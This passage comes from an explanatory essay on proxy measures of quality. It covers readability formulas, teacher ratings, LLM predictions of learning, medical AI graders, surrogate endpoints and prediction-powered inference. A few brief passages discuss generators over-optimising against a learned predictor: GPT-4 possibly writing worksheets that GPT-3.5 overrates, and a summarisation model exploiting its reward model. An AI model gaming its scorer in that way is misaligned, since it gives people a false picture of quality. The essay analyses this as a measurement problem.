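They add 3.6365 if more than 5% of the words are difficult. Here a higher score means a harder text.

A passage from an American reading series shows how the formulas work. In one sentence, a tree, given a chance before the next fire, "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark over the burned part". An adapted version ended the sentence after "wounds" and began another, "It will grow new bark over the burned part."

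| | Original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 23 | 24 |
| Sentences | 1 | 2 |
| Syllables | 29 | 29 |
| Flesch score | 77 | 92 |
| School level in Flesch's table | 7th grade | 5th grade |

Adding a full stop and changing a few small words made the passage two grades easier by Flesch's measure. If every word counts as familiar, its Dale–Chall score falls only from 1.1 to 0.6, both in that formula's easiest band. Neither formula measures the loss of the original's statement that growing bark is how the tree heals, which readers of the adapted version have to work out for themselves.

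### How well the formulas predict comprehension

In *Varying Approaches to Readability Measurement*, Chall (1996) reports that formula scores correlate at about 0.6 to 0.9 with independent measures of difficulty, such as comprehension tests, and that newer formulas tend to do better. These results are impressive because the formulas ignore meaning, and shuffling the words within each sentence would not change their scores.

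But the correlations depend on which texts the researchers compared. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, point out that researchers usually averaged pupils' results by grade and tested a very wide range of texts. A seventh-grade teacher can already tell a first reading book from a physics textbook. In one widely cited study, features of the text explained 80% to 85% of the variation in comprehension scores. When other researchers repeated it with seventh-grade pupils and texts meant for them, the features explained only 20% to 40%, so the correlation fell from about 0.9 to between 0.45 and 0.63. The model trained on cartoon captions was also much less accurate when the captions were close in quality.

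*Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) cites a review in which 39 of 65 studies found a positive correlation between the formulas' estimates and how well people read. Among studies that measured comprehension rather than reading speed, only half did. The paper also cites a test in which 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of instructions were. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.65 with Flesch scores, so the cadets tended to find instructions more understandable when their Flesch scores marked them as harder. With only nine texts, this could be chance, but it doesn't support using the formula.

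### Writing to the formula

Flesch advised writers to shorten their words and sentences until they got the score they wanted. Publishers had a strong reason to do this because some American states, according to Bruce and colleagues, would consider a reading series only if it met certain criteria based on readability formulas. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) warned that the resulting textbooks were sometimes harder to understand.

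Davison and Kantor (1982) compared four texts written mainly for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers. Some changes, such as splitting complex sentences, seemed intended to improve readability formula scores, and some of these made the text harder to follow. The adaptations worked best where the adaptor wrote conscientiously instead of trying to reach a score. They based these findings on a close reading of the texts and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

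Several experiments with readers support their view. Anderson and Davison describe one from 1979 in which researchers rewrote jury instructions in two ways. One version used shorter sentences and simpler words, which improved its readability scores but did not help people remember the instructions and sometimes made their recall worse. The other put the information the researchers considered important first, cut distractions, and matched each sentence's structure to its meaning. People remembered and paraphrased this version significantly better, although its readability scores had barely changed. In a 1984 experiment, third-grade pupils remembered more of two stories after researchers had clarified them, even though the changes made the stories a grade harder by another readability formula.

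This happens because long words and sentences often accompany difficulty without causing much of it, which makes it an example of the causal kind of Goodhart's law. A text about an unfamiliar subject contains unfamiliar words, and replacing them does not make the subject familiar. When researchers replaced between a sixth and a third of the content words in school texts with harder synonyms, such as "descending" for "falling", word difficulty explained only about 4% of the variation in comprehension.

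Chall had helped to create one of the formulas, but she agreed that writers should not follow them mechanically. She reviewed earlier research and found that simpler words and sentences helped readers when the changes were large, or when the writer also improved other things, such as the organisation. She defended the formulas as rough measures. This is compatible with the evidence from rewriting, because a formula can sort books whose writers were not trying to satisfy it and still be a bad guide for someone writing a book.

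### Feeling of learning and actual learning

Even a perfect measure of ease might not identify the text that teaches the most. Chall describes experiments in which the psychologist Walter Kintsch and colleagues gave readers well-organised and poorly organised versions of the same texts. Sixth-grade pupils did better with the well-organised versions, but college students wrote better summaries of the poorly organised ones. Kintsch and colleagues suggested that the stronger readers understood the texts more deeply because they had to work out the connections.

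Students may not notice when extra effort is helping them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) tested this on 149 physics students at Harvard. For one topic, half the students listened to a polished lecture, while the other half worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The halves swapped methods for another topic. Both methods used the same material, and after each class the students took a test and rated how much they felt they had learned.

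Students scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was about 0.56 standard deviations lower. A predictor that matched their ratings perfectly would have rated the lecture higher. The study covered only two topics at one selective university, and it compared ways of teaching rather than textbooks. Still, a book that explains every step smoothly could have the same appeal as a polished lecture.

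Universities also collect students' ratings of their teachers. The best way to compare these ratings with learning is to study large courses in which several teachers each take one section and every student sits the same exam. Researchers can then correlate each section's average teacher rating with its average exam mark. A well-known 1981 analysis of such studies found an average correlation of 0.43.

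*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) argued that this figure came from small studies and selective publication. A study with ten sections needs a correlation of at least 0.63 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to overstate the correlation. The larger studies found little or no correlation. When Uttl and colleagues combined 97 studies, they found no significant relation between ratings and learning, and estimated that ratings explain at most 1% of the variation in learning.

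Ratings that explain 1% of the variation in learning have a correlation of 0.1 with it. If a university chose the highest-rated of ten teachers, we would expect that teacher's section to learn only about 0.15 standard deviations more than the average section. This is 0.1 multiplied by 1.54, the expected top rating among ten, in standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.43, the gain would be 0.66 standard deviations.

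Whether students like a textbook may matter more than these results suggest, because students can choose not to read a book they dislike, but they usually still hear a lecture they dislike. A publisher would therefore need to measure how much students learn when they choose how long to read, because an experiment that makes everyone finish the chapter would miss this effect.

### GPT-3.5 as a teaching expert

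He-Yueya and colleagues tried to predict learning directly. They first planned to have a language model play a pupil, but models were bad at acting as if they lacked knowledge. When told to act as a beginner watching an algebra video, GPT-4 solved about 40% of the quiz problems after only six sentences of the transcript. The researchers therefore asked GPT-3.5 to act as an expert and predict each pupil's test score from the teaching material and the pupil's ratings, from 1 to 5, for setting up systems of equations and for solving them.

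To check the predictions, the researchers tried to reproduce two known findings about teaching. One, the *expertise reversal effect*, is that beginners learn more from problems with worked solutions than from solving everything themselves, but this advantage disappears or reverses for more advanced pupils. An earlier experiment with 42 girls at a Sydney school had found that worked solutions helped the weaker pupils and made no significant difference to the stronger ones. The researchers created 120 imaginary pupils and gave half of them eight algebra problems to solve and the other half the same problems with solutions to four of them. GPT-3.5's predictions showed the same pattern as the Sydney experiment.

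The *variability effect* is that varied problems help students only if they have attention to spare. In an experiment with 60 students at a technical school, variety improved learning from worked solutions but made no difference to students who solved the problems unaided. GPT-3.5 reproduced this pattern too.

GPT-3.5 had probably read about both effects in training. The researchers reply that their prompts did not mention the effects and that their problems were new and came from a different area of mathematics. This suggests that GPT-3.5 could apply what it had read, which is useful in an expert. But two successes do not show how often it would correctly predict findings it had not read about. The test also compared only the direction of the effects, not their size.

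The number of imaginary pupils also gives a false impression of precision. Two skills with five levels each allow only 25 different pupils, so many of the 120 were duplicates. Adding more imaginary pupils would make the differences between groups look more statistically certain without providing evidence about real pupils.

### Worksheets written to please GPT-3.5

He-Yueya and colleagues then had GPT-4 write algebra worksheets for a pupil with the lowest rating in both skills. They gave it up to eight earlier worksheets with their predicted scores and asked it to write a better one. They told it how the score was calculated but not which questions were on the test. GPT-4 wrote three worksheets in each of 19 rounds, and GPT-3.5 scored each worksheet three times.

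The original worksheet, which began with a simple addition problem about sugar in a cake, had a predicted test score of 20%. The predicted scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. One of the best worksheets scored 87%, but it is hard to believe that three practice problems could turn one of the weakest pupils into one who gets nearly everything right.

That worksheet also has a flaw that its score does not reflect, which is that none of its three problems has whole-number answers. In one, a zoo has 29 animals, all giraffes or zebras, and the number of giraffes is two more than three times the number of zebras, which gives 6.75 zebras. The other two are about theatre seats and flowers. A pupil who solved them all correctly could easily think they had made a mistake, and the worksheet has no answers to check against. A worksheet with a predicted score of only 34% had two problems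 with sensible answers, although another of its problems wrongly gave crows four legs.

The high-scoring worksheet gave the pupil the equations for every problem, which may be why GPT-3.5 rated it higher. Only a trial with pupils could show whether this helps beginners or removes the need to practise setting up equations, which the test also required.

The researchers instead recruited 95 people with teaching experience through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and showed them pairs drawn from ten of the worksheets. The participants saw two sample test questions and judged which worksheet would improve a pupil's test performance more, so they too were predicting learning rather than just saying which worksheet they liked. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 270 ratings from 56 participants, or six ratings per pair.

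The teachers' preferences correlated with GPT-3.5's predictions at 0.661. This is statistically significant, but with only ten worksheets the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 0.91. The teachers often could not distinguish worksheets with predicted scores between 60% and 90%, so much of the agreement may come from recognising the worst worksheets, which is much easier than finding the best.

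No students used the worksheets, so the gains that teachers could not see may be real improvements they missed, or GPT-4 may have learned to write what GPT-3.5 overrates. He-Yueya and colleagues recommend such models only as a rough first check to speed up design, and say the models should not replace studies with students. The results support that use. A designer with 57 drafts could use a model to discard the obviously unsuitable ones, then test a few of the rest with students.

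### Simulated and real students

Newer models may be better at simulating pupils than GPT-4 was, and researchers have developed stricter ways to check. *TutorGym* (2025), a paper on software for testing artificial tutors and students, describes the usual method. Researchers plot how often a simulated learner makes mistakes as it practises, then compare this *learning curve* with those of real students. Older programs based on theories of learning have matched human curves closely, partly because they can learn from a few examples. According to *TutorGym*, nobody had directly compared language models with these programs on this test.

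*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compares a simulated student's replies to a tutor with what the real student wrote at the same point. One measure uses a separate model to estimate how much the student's mastery of each skill changed after each reply. Others compare the wording or estimate how likely the real tutor's next message would have been after the simulated reply. The paper cites earlier findings that language models often fail to reproduce even basic patterns in how students write.

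These are better checks than reproducing two famous effects, but passing them would not be enough to judge a textbook. A simulated student could make realistic mistakes while using one book and still learn the same amount from every book. To choose between books, the simulation has to correctly predict how much more students learn from one than from another. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025), a study of letting students skip steps they have already mastered, used learning rates estimated from real data to make its simulation more realistic, but it still describes checking simulated learners against the outcomes that matter as a key research challenge.

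In *Learning in Context* (2025), a language model adapted teaching material to each student's studies and interests. Experts ranked the results well above standard material for engagement and relevance. This approval is a good reason to try such material, but an example about football can be relevant to a football fan and still explain the idea badly.

The most convincing test of a predictor would be to assign competing materials to students at random and see whether they learned most from the ones it rated highest. If two worksheets differ by 0.2 standard deviations in how much students learn from them, a researcher would need about 390 students per worksheet to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the students beforehand could reduce this to about 200 if their earlier and later scores correlated at 0.7. The researcher would need to repeat the test with many pairs of worksheets,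 because the predictor could be right about one pair by chance.

### Choosing educational web pages for language models

Developers of language models use predictors of educational quality to choose web pages for training. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, particularly for school pupils. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and used it to filter a much larger collection. The pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of about 1.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

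Unlike the worksheet study, this one tested the learners, which were language models. Those trained on the selected pages did better on exam-style questions than those trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Filtering raised scores from about 33% to 37% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and from about 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The classifier therefore picked pages that were useful for training, even though its ratings came from another model.

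This is weak evidence that the same pages would teach people well. A language model in training reads millions of pages in no particular order, and it cannot get bored or give up. It can learn a fact from a dry page that assumes knowledge spread across many other pages. A pupil may have only one book, which needs to introduce ideas in a sensible order, provide suitable practice and hold the pupil's attention. Llama also rated each page separately, so the classifier could not learn to judge whether one chapter prepares a reader for the next.

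## Whether treatments can be judged without waiting for patients' outcomes

Suppose a company is testing a drug for liver disease. A model could predict how a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue, would grade a sample of a patient's liver, whether other doctors would approve of the advice the patient receives, or whether the patient will live longer. Only the last is a prediction about the patient's health, and a model that predicts one of these well may predict the others badly.

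### Reading liver biopsies

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Drug trials measure it with biopsies, small samples of liver tissue. Pathologists grade the fat from 0 to 3, the inflammation from 0 to 3, the ballooning (swelling of damaged cells) from 0 to 2 and the scarring from 0 to 4. They often disagree, so trials commonly have two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settle any differences.

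AIM-NASH, a program made by the American company PathAI, predicts these grades from a scanned image. It is also called AIM-MASH, after the disease's new name. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed it for use in drug trials, and EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI built it. Seventy-six pathologists marked features such as fat and scar tissue on thousands of images, and neural networks learned to find these features in new ones. Ten specialists then graded whole slides, and another network learned to turn the marked features into grades. During training it treated each specialist's grade as

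grade given = underlying grade + that specialist's usual deviation

When AIM-NASH grades a new slide, it leaves out the specialists' individual deviations. This removes any one specialist's habit of grading high or low, but not a mistake that all ten share.

The main test used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs. A panel of two pathologists, with a third to break ties, supplied the reference grades. Other pathologists graded the biopsies unaided or reviewed AIM-NASH's grades. PathAI measured agreement with the panel by weighted kappa:

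weighted kappa = 1 − (average difference between two readings of the same biopsy) ÷ (average difference expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column below comes from a separate study, cited by the EMA, in which two panels of three experts graded the same slides from 100 biopsies.

| Feature | Unaided pathologist and panel | Pathologist with AIM-NASH and panel | Two expert panels |
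|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

AIM-NASH made no real difference for fat and scarring, but it helped with inflammation and ballooning, which pathologists find hardest to grade. Agreement on inflammation is still only moderate, but the two expert panels hardly did better, so there may be little room for improvement. This comparison is rough because the studies used different biopsies.

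AIM-NASH grades slides much more consistently than pathologists do. It gave the same grade 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature, when technicians scanned the same slides on three different days, and 85% to 91% of the time when three laboratories scanned them. Two pathologists reading the same slide agreed 45% to 70% of the time. The repeated scans are more fairly compared with one pathologist reading a slide twice, for which a published study found 55% to 72% agreement, although the EMA thought that study might be close to a worst case. PathAI (2025) advertises the program as 100% repeatable, which is true when it runs again on the same image but not when someone scans the slide again.

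Consistency matters in a trial that compares biopsies from before and after treatment, because random grading errors can hide a drug's effect. But a program that made the same mistake every time would also be consistent, so the agreement with the panel is better evidence that the grades are right.

### What the regulators qualified

An EMA committee adopted the agency's first opinion on an AI-based method on 27 February 2025. The FDA (2025) followed on 8 December, making AIM-NASH the first AI tool it had qualified for drug development. Qualification lets drug companies use a tool for a stated purpose without resubmitting the evidence for it with each new drug.

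In Europe, AIM-NASH is qualified to help a single pathologist grade biopsies in mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials, both to decide which patients can enter and to measure the results. The slide images must come from one model of scanner. The qualification covers only the current version of AIM-NASH, and a major change might require a new qualification.

A pathologist still checks that the slide is usable, looks for signs of other diseases, and accepts or rejects each grade. The FDA holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation. The saving is that each biopsy needs one pathologist instead of two or three.

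Under the procedure the EMA reviewed, a pathologist who differs from AIM-NASH by one grade is expected to accept the program's grade. A difference of two grades sends the slide to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's grade stands. Ballooning has only three grades, so a pathologist can reject the program's ballooning grade because of a difference in grade only if one grade is 0 and the other is 2. Yet a drug may improve a particular patient's ballooning by only one grade. The procedure reduces differences between pathologists partly by limiting how often they can overrule the program. The EMA advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on whether people or AIM-NASH graded the rejected slides.

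### Grading medical advice

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. It has more than 48,000 criteria, according to *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a paper on a similar test. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each one.

To check whether this grader could be trusted, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 verdicts given by the 186 physicians. For most answers, two physicians judged the same criterion. The physicians decided an answer met the criterion 77% of the time, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

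With so many positive verdicts, simple agreement is misleading. A grader that always said "met" would match a physician 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses *macro F1*, which gives equal weight to the two verdicts. For each verdict,

F1 = 2a ÷ (2a + d)

where *a* is the share of cases in which both graders gave that verdict and *d* is the share in which they differed. Macro F1 is the average of the two results. The grader that always says "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44.

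GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as the grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709. For comparison, if two physicians differ on 22% of answers and each says "met" 77% of the time, they both say "met" on 66% and "not met" on 12%. Their F1 is then 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", an average of 0.69. This rough calculation supports OpenAI's conclusion that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

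Agreement among the physicians is a modest standard. They differed on 22% of answers, and two verdicts drawn at random would differ 35% of the time, so Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.38. The physicians therefore agreed about as well as the people who compared jokes for *HumorRank*, whose alpha was 0.42, and better than the raters of the edited headlines, whose alpha was 0.20.

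Borgohain and Mariathas tried to explain why the physicians disagreed. They found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 82% to disagreement over particular cases, but this figure is too high because it includes differences in answer quality that every physician recognised. More usefully, they found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Giving physicians more information about the patient might therefore make their ratings more reliable, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

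Clearer criteria may not bring models' grades closer to doctors'. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five language models grade texts, then rewrote the criteria on which the models disagreed most. On news summaries, the models then agreed more with one another, but no more with human experts. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. Of the six versions of the grading instructions Han and Kim tried, OpenAI's had the lowest macro F1, at 0.619, and the best version reached 0.689.

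These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.709, because Han and Kim compared the models' majority verdict with the physicians' majority verdict and left out ties. But only two physicians judged most answers, so the remaining cases were mostly ones in which the physicians agreed. The models were therefore often wrong even when the physicians were unanimous, so disagreement among physicians can't be the only thing limiting the grader's score. Han and Kim ran the models with little or no reasoning, which may have lowered the models' scores.

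Other medical tests from 2026 report better agreement:

- *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test that uses the same measure, reports a macro F1 of 0.759 for GPT-5.1. A small model scored 0.777 before training on physicians' verdicts and 0.826 afterwards.
- *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that a grader with written criteria had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, against 0.26 for a language model without them. The statistical tests imply only about 50 cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain.
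- *MedRealMM* (2026) reports agreement of 0.81 to 0.83 between three language models and physicians, but on a measure called Gwet's AC1. This assumes less agreement by chance when one verdict is common. The HealthBench physicians, whose alpha is about 0.38, would score about 0.66 on it.

Training a grader on doctors' verdicts seems to help, as training on the crowd's choices did for cartoon captions. But even a grader that matched doctors perfectly would only predict what they think of an answer. Even if they all approved of advice to see a specialist within a week, the patient might be unable to get an appointment or decide not to go. To find out whether higher-scoring advice makes people healthier, researchers would have to give patients different advice at random and track their health.

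### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Surrogate endpoints are quick measurements that stand in for patients' outcomes. The best-known warning about them comes from treating extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. In the late 1960s hospitals began to monitor patients' heart rhythms continuously, and doctors came to think these beats might precede fatal rhythms. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, a review of research on these beats, doctors treated them for two decades without evidence from trials that this helped.

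An early trial of lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heart rhythms, contained a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a paper on the statistics of trials, gives the figures. The researchers gave lorcainide to 48 people who had probably had a heart attack and a placebo to 47 others. After six weeks, 8% of the lorcainide patients whose rhythm the researchers could still measure had severe irregularities, compared with 38% on placebo. But nine of the lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against irregular rhythms and noted that they had not designed the trial to study survival.

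Both statements were correct, but the 8% is a poor summary of how the patients fared. Researchers could measure heart rhythm only in people who were still alive and taking part, so the figure would have left out anyone the drug had killed. By then, 24 of the 48 patients on lorcainide remained in the study.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of drug safety, lists the drugs as encainide, flecainide and moricizine. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of how doctors should use flecainide, reports the results for the first two. Of 1,498 patients, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months,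 because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from irregular rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common.

CAST tested these drugs only in patients who had had a heart attack within the previous two years, so it does not show that they harm everyone. The flecainide review argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, to people with other heart conditions. A surrogate may work in one group of patients and fail in another.

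### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. A test of whether the treatment affects *S* should also be a valid test of whether it affects *T*. The main condition he gave for this is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient had must add nothing to what you know about the outcome. The surrogate S must also carry some information about the outcome T, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T).

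The condition is useful because it leaves the treatment no other route to the outcome. If it holds, the outcomes under a treatment are

P(T | Z) = sum over all values of S of P(T | S) × P(S | Z)

The treatment appears only in the last term. If it does not change the surrogate, it cannot change the outcome.

A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome is not enough. Suppose each extra heartbeat per hour shortens a patient's life by a tenth of a year, starting from ten years. A drug halves the number of extra beats but also damages the heart in another way, which costs three years. For four patients, the results would be:

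| Beats per hour without drug | Years lived without drug | Beats per hour with drug | Years expected from the beats | Years lived with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 30 | 7 | 15 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 6 | 20 | 8 | 5 |

The number of extra heartbeats an hour predicts survival perfectly among patients without the drug, and also among patients with it. Based on its effect on these beats, the drug should raise average survival from 7.5 years to 8.75, but it lowers average survival to 5.75. Prentice's condition fails because a patient with 10 extra beats an hour lives nine years without the drug and six with it.

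The criterion is hard to use because checking it requires data on the true outcome under the treatment, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. Researchers can check it with completed trials of similar drugs and hope that it also holds for the new one. This is reasonable when the drugs work in the same way, but the new drug may have a side effect that the earlier ones lacked. A trial may also be too small to show that the criterion fails.

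### From biopsy grades to patients' health

The grades that AIM-NASH predicts are themselves a surrogate for patients' outcomes. PathAI notes that companies can use them in applications for the FDA's accelerated approval. In the title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, PathAI proposed the program's scores as a surrogate endpoint. The regulators later qualified AIM-NASH only as an aid for pathologists, so they did not decide that a drug that improves its grades will lengthen patients' lives.

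*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a study of the program, reports that finer-grained versions of its scores strongly predicted how long patients with severe scarring survived without their disease progressing. This makes the scores more credible as a measure of how ill someone is. But the finding is a correlation, like the one in the heartbeat example, so it cannot show that changing the score with a drug would change the patient's outcome.

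Regulators may eventually accept a quicker measure than a biopsy. In August 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted a company's proposal to consider liver stiffness, which a scan can measure without taking tissue, as a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict deaths and serious liver problems in some MASH patients. This was the first step, and the company still has to agree with the FDA on what evidence it needs and then collect it.

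In both cases, patients still take the drug and researchers still measure what happens to them. A model that predicted a trial's result in advance would not have those measurements. Neither the qualification of AIM-NASH nor the FDA's decision on liver stiffness allows a company to submit such a prediction instead of a trial.

A forecast could be very useful for deciding what to test and still be a bad basis for approval. Suppose 20 of every 100 drugs that enter trials work, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the drugs that work and 80% of those that don't. It would predict success for 16 drugs that work and 16 that don't. A company that tested only those 32 would raise its success rate from 20% to 50%, but it would miss four drugs that work. If a regulator approved all 32 without trials, half the drugs it put on the market would be useless.

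The same calculation applies to predicting which patients will respond to a drug, although a doctor can often stop a treatment that isn't working. A doctor can't do this in time when the harm is sudden, as it was in CAST.

### What medicine asks of a stand-in

AIM-NASH had to meet strict conditions even though it only helps pathologists read slides. PathAI specified exactly what the program was for. Before the main test, the company set the pass mark, which required agreement with the panel to be no more than 0.1 below that of unaided pathologists. It tested the program on slides from trials not used in training, and it froze the program before the final tests.

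The EMA applied these standards flexibly. AIM-NASH colours the parts of an image where it finds each feature, and this colouring narrowly missed its target for ballooning. The EMA accepted this because pathologists disagree about which cells are ballooned. It also accepted that the test included few biopsies with mild disease; fewer than 1% showed no scarring. Few patients with mild disease take part in these trials, so the program's weakness there matters less than in ordinary practice.

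Someone building a predictor of humour could adopt most of this. They could name the audience, choose the pass mark in advance, and test the predictor on jokes by writers it has never seen. They could also use Prentice's condition, with the way the jokes were produced in place of the treatment:

P(rating | score, generator) = P(rating | score)

This requires jokes with the same predicted score to get the same human ratings whichever generator wrote them. The condition clearly failed for OpenAI's heavily trained summarisation model, because people disliked summaries that the reward model scored very highly. Checking the condition is far easier for jokes than for drugs, since listeners react within seconds. People who rely on predicted ratings therefore have less excuse than drug companies for not confirming their predictions.

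Freezing the predictor, as was done with AIM-NASH, is harder to copy when predicting judgements of humour or quality. It works for AIM-NASH partly because a patient's liver does not adapt to the program. A company might favour whichever of its drugs gets the best grades, but it can test only a few drugs on patients, whereas a generator can make thousands of attempts to raise its score. Refitting the predictor to new ratings slows this overoptimisation, but each refit produces a new version that has not passed the original tests.

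## How many human ratings a predictor can save

A predictor that often misjudges jokes can still save human ratings, as long as people rate enough jokes to measure its errors. How many it saves depends on whether the user wants to measure the average quality of a set, select the best items or train a generator.

### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to measure an average with a predictor of unknown accuracy. The predictor scores every item and people rate a random sample. The researcher then subtracts the predictor's average error on the sample from its average score on everything else:

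estimate = average score of the unrated items − average of (score − human rating) on the rated items

Suppose 30 people rate each of 100 jokes, chosen at random from a collection of 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings average 2.2, and the predictor's ratings of the same jokes average 2.5, so the predictor overrates them by 0.3 on average. Its ratings of the other 900 jokes average 2.6, and subtracting 0.3 gives a corrected estimate of 2.3 for those jokes.

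The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ number of rated items + variance of the scores ÷ number of unrated items)

If the standard deviation is 1 for the jokes' average human ratings, 0.8 for the predictor's scores and 0.6 for its errors, the scores correlate with the human averages at 0.8. The margin of error is then 0.13, compared with 0.20 from the 100 human averages alone. Without the predictor, people would have to rate about 230 jokes to get the same precision.

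The method makes no assumption about how the predictor works, but the rated jokes must be a random sample of the collection, because the error on hand-picked jokes may not be typical. The researcher must also have fitted the predictor to other jokes, since a model may have memorised its training examples. The researcher could fit the model to half of the rated jokes and use the other half for the correction, then swap the halves and average the results.

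Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data where they already knew the answer. In one test, they used volunteers' classifications of telescope images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. This took 189 human classifications with a predictor and 449 without one. Across six such problems, the saving ranged from 15% to 60%. Simply averaging the predictions gave a misleading answer every time. None of the problems involved humour or writing, where people disagree much more.

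### How the saving depends on accuracy

The plain correction can do worse than ignoring the predictor. If the predictor's scores vary as much as the ratings do but correlate with them at only 0.4, its errors have 1.2 times the variance of the ratings. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the predictions by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 ignores the predictor. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from human ratings alone, and the human sample is worth

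1 ÷ (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

times its actual size. Here ρ is the correlation between scores and human ratings, *n* is the number of rated items and *N* the number of unrated ones. When *N* is much larger than *n*, this becomes 1/(1 − ρ²). Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn it into a rule for planning studies, which is that the predictor cuts the number of items people must rate by a share of about ρ².

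| Correlation | Share of human work saved, with plentiful predictions | Value of the human sample, with plentiful predictions | Value with 100 rated and 900 unrated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.8 | 64% | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 times | 3.7 times |

The researcher has to estimate the best weight from the rated items, so the guarantee is less reliable when few items are rated.

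Disagreement between raters limits the saving too, because it limits the correlation. With ratings as inconsistent as those of the edited headlines, even a perfect predictor would correlate at only 0.45 with single ratings, and would save a fifth of them. If 30 people rated each joke, it would correlate at 0.94 with their averages and could save far more, but rating each joke 30 times is a wasteful way to measure the average of a collection. Spreading the same 3,000 ratings over all 1,000 jokes, three to a joke, would give as precise an estimate as a perfect predictor could with 30 ratings for each of 100 jokes. Someone who only wants the average should therefore spread the ratings out before considering a predictor. Spreading them out is harder when each item takes a lot of work to try, as with a worksheet that needs its own class of pupils.

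Many researchers want to know which of two generators is better, rather than how good either is. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) adapted the method to this question for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. When both systems translate the same texts, the share of human work saved is about the squared correlation between the difference in their human ratings on each text and the difference in their predicted scores. The correlation between these differences can be much lower than the correlation between the ratings and scores themselves. For example, a predictor may rate individual jokes well because it recognises which prompts are easy to be funny about, but this doesn't help it compare two generators that answer the same prompts.

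The formula squares the correlation, so a predictor can save human ratings even if its scores tend to fall as people's ratings rise. The human sample shows that the correlation is negative, so the predictor gets a negative weight.

### A judge no better than the model it grades

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that under certain conditions a language-model judge can at most halve the number of human judgements needed. People and the judge must both give each output a yes or a no. People must grade a random sample, and the method of combining their grades with the judge's must give an unbiased estimate of the model's true score. The judge must also agree with people at least half the time, but no more often than people give the model's outputs a yes. On questions with two possible answers, this last condition means the judge is no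 more accurate than the model it grades.

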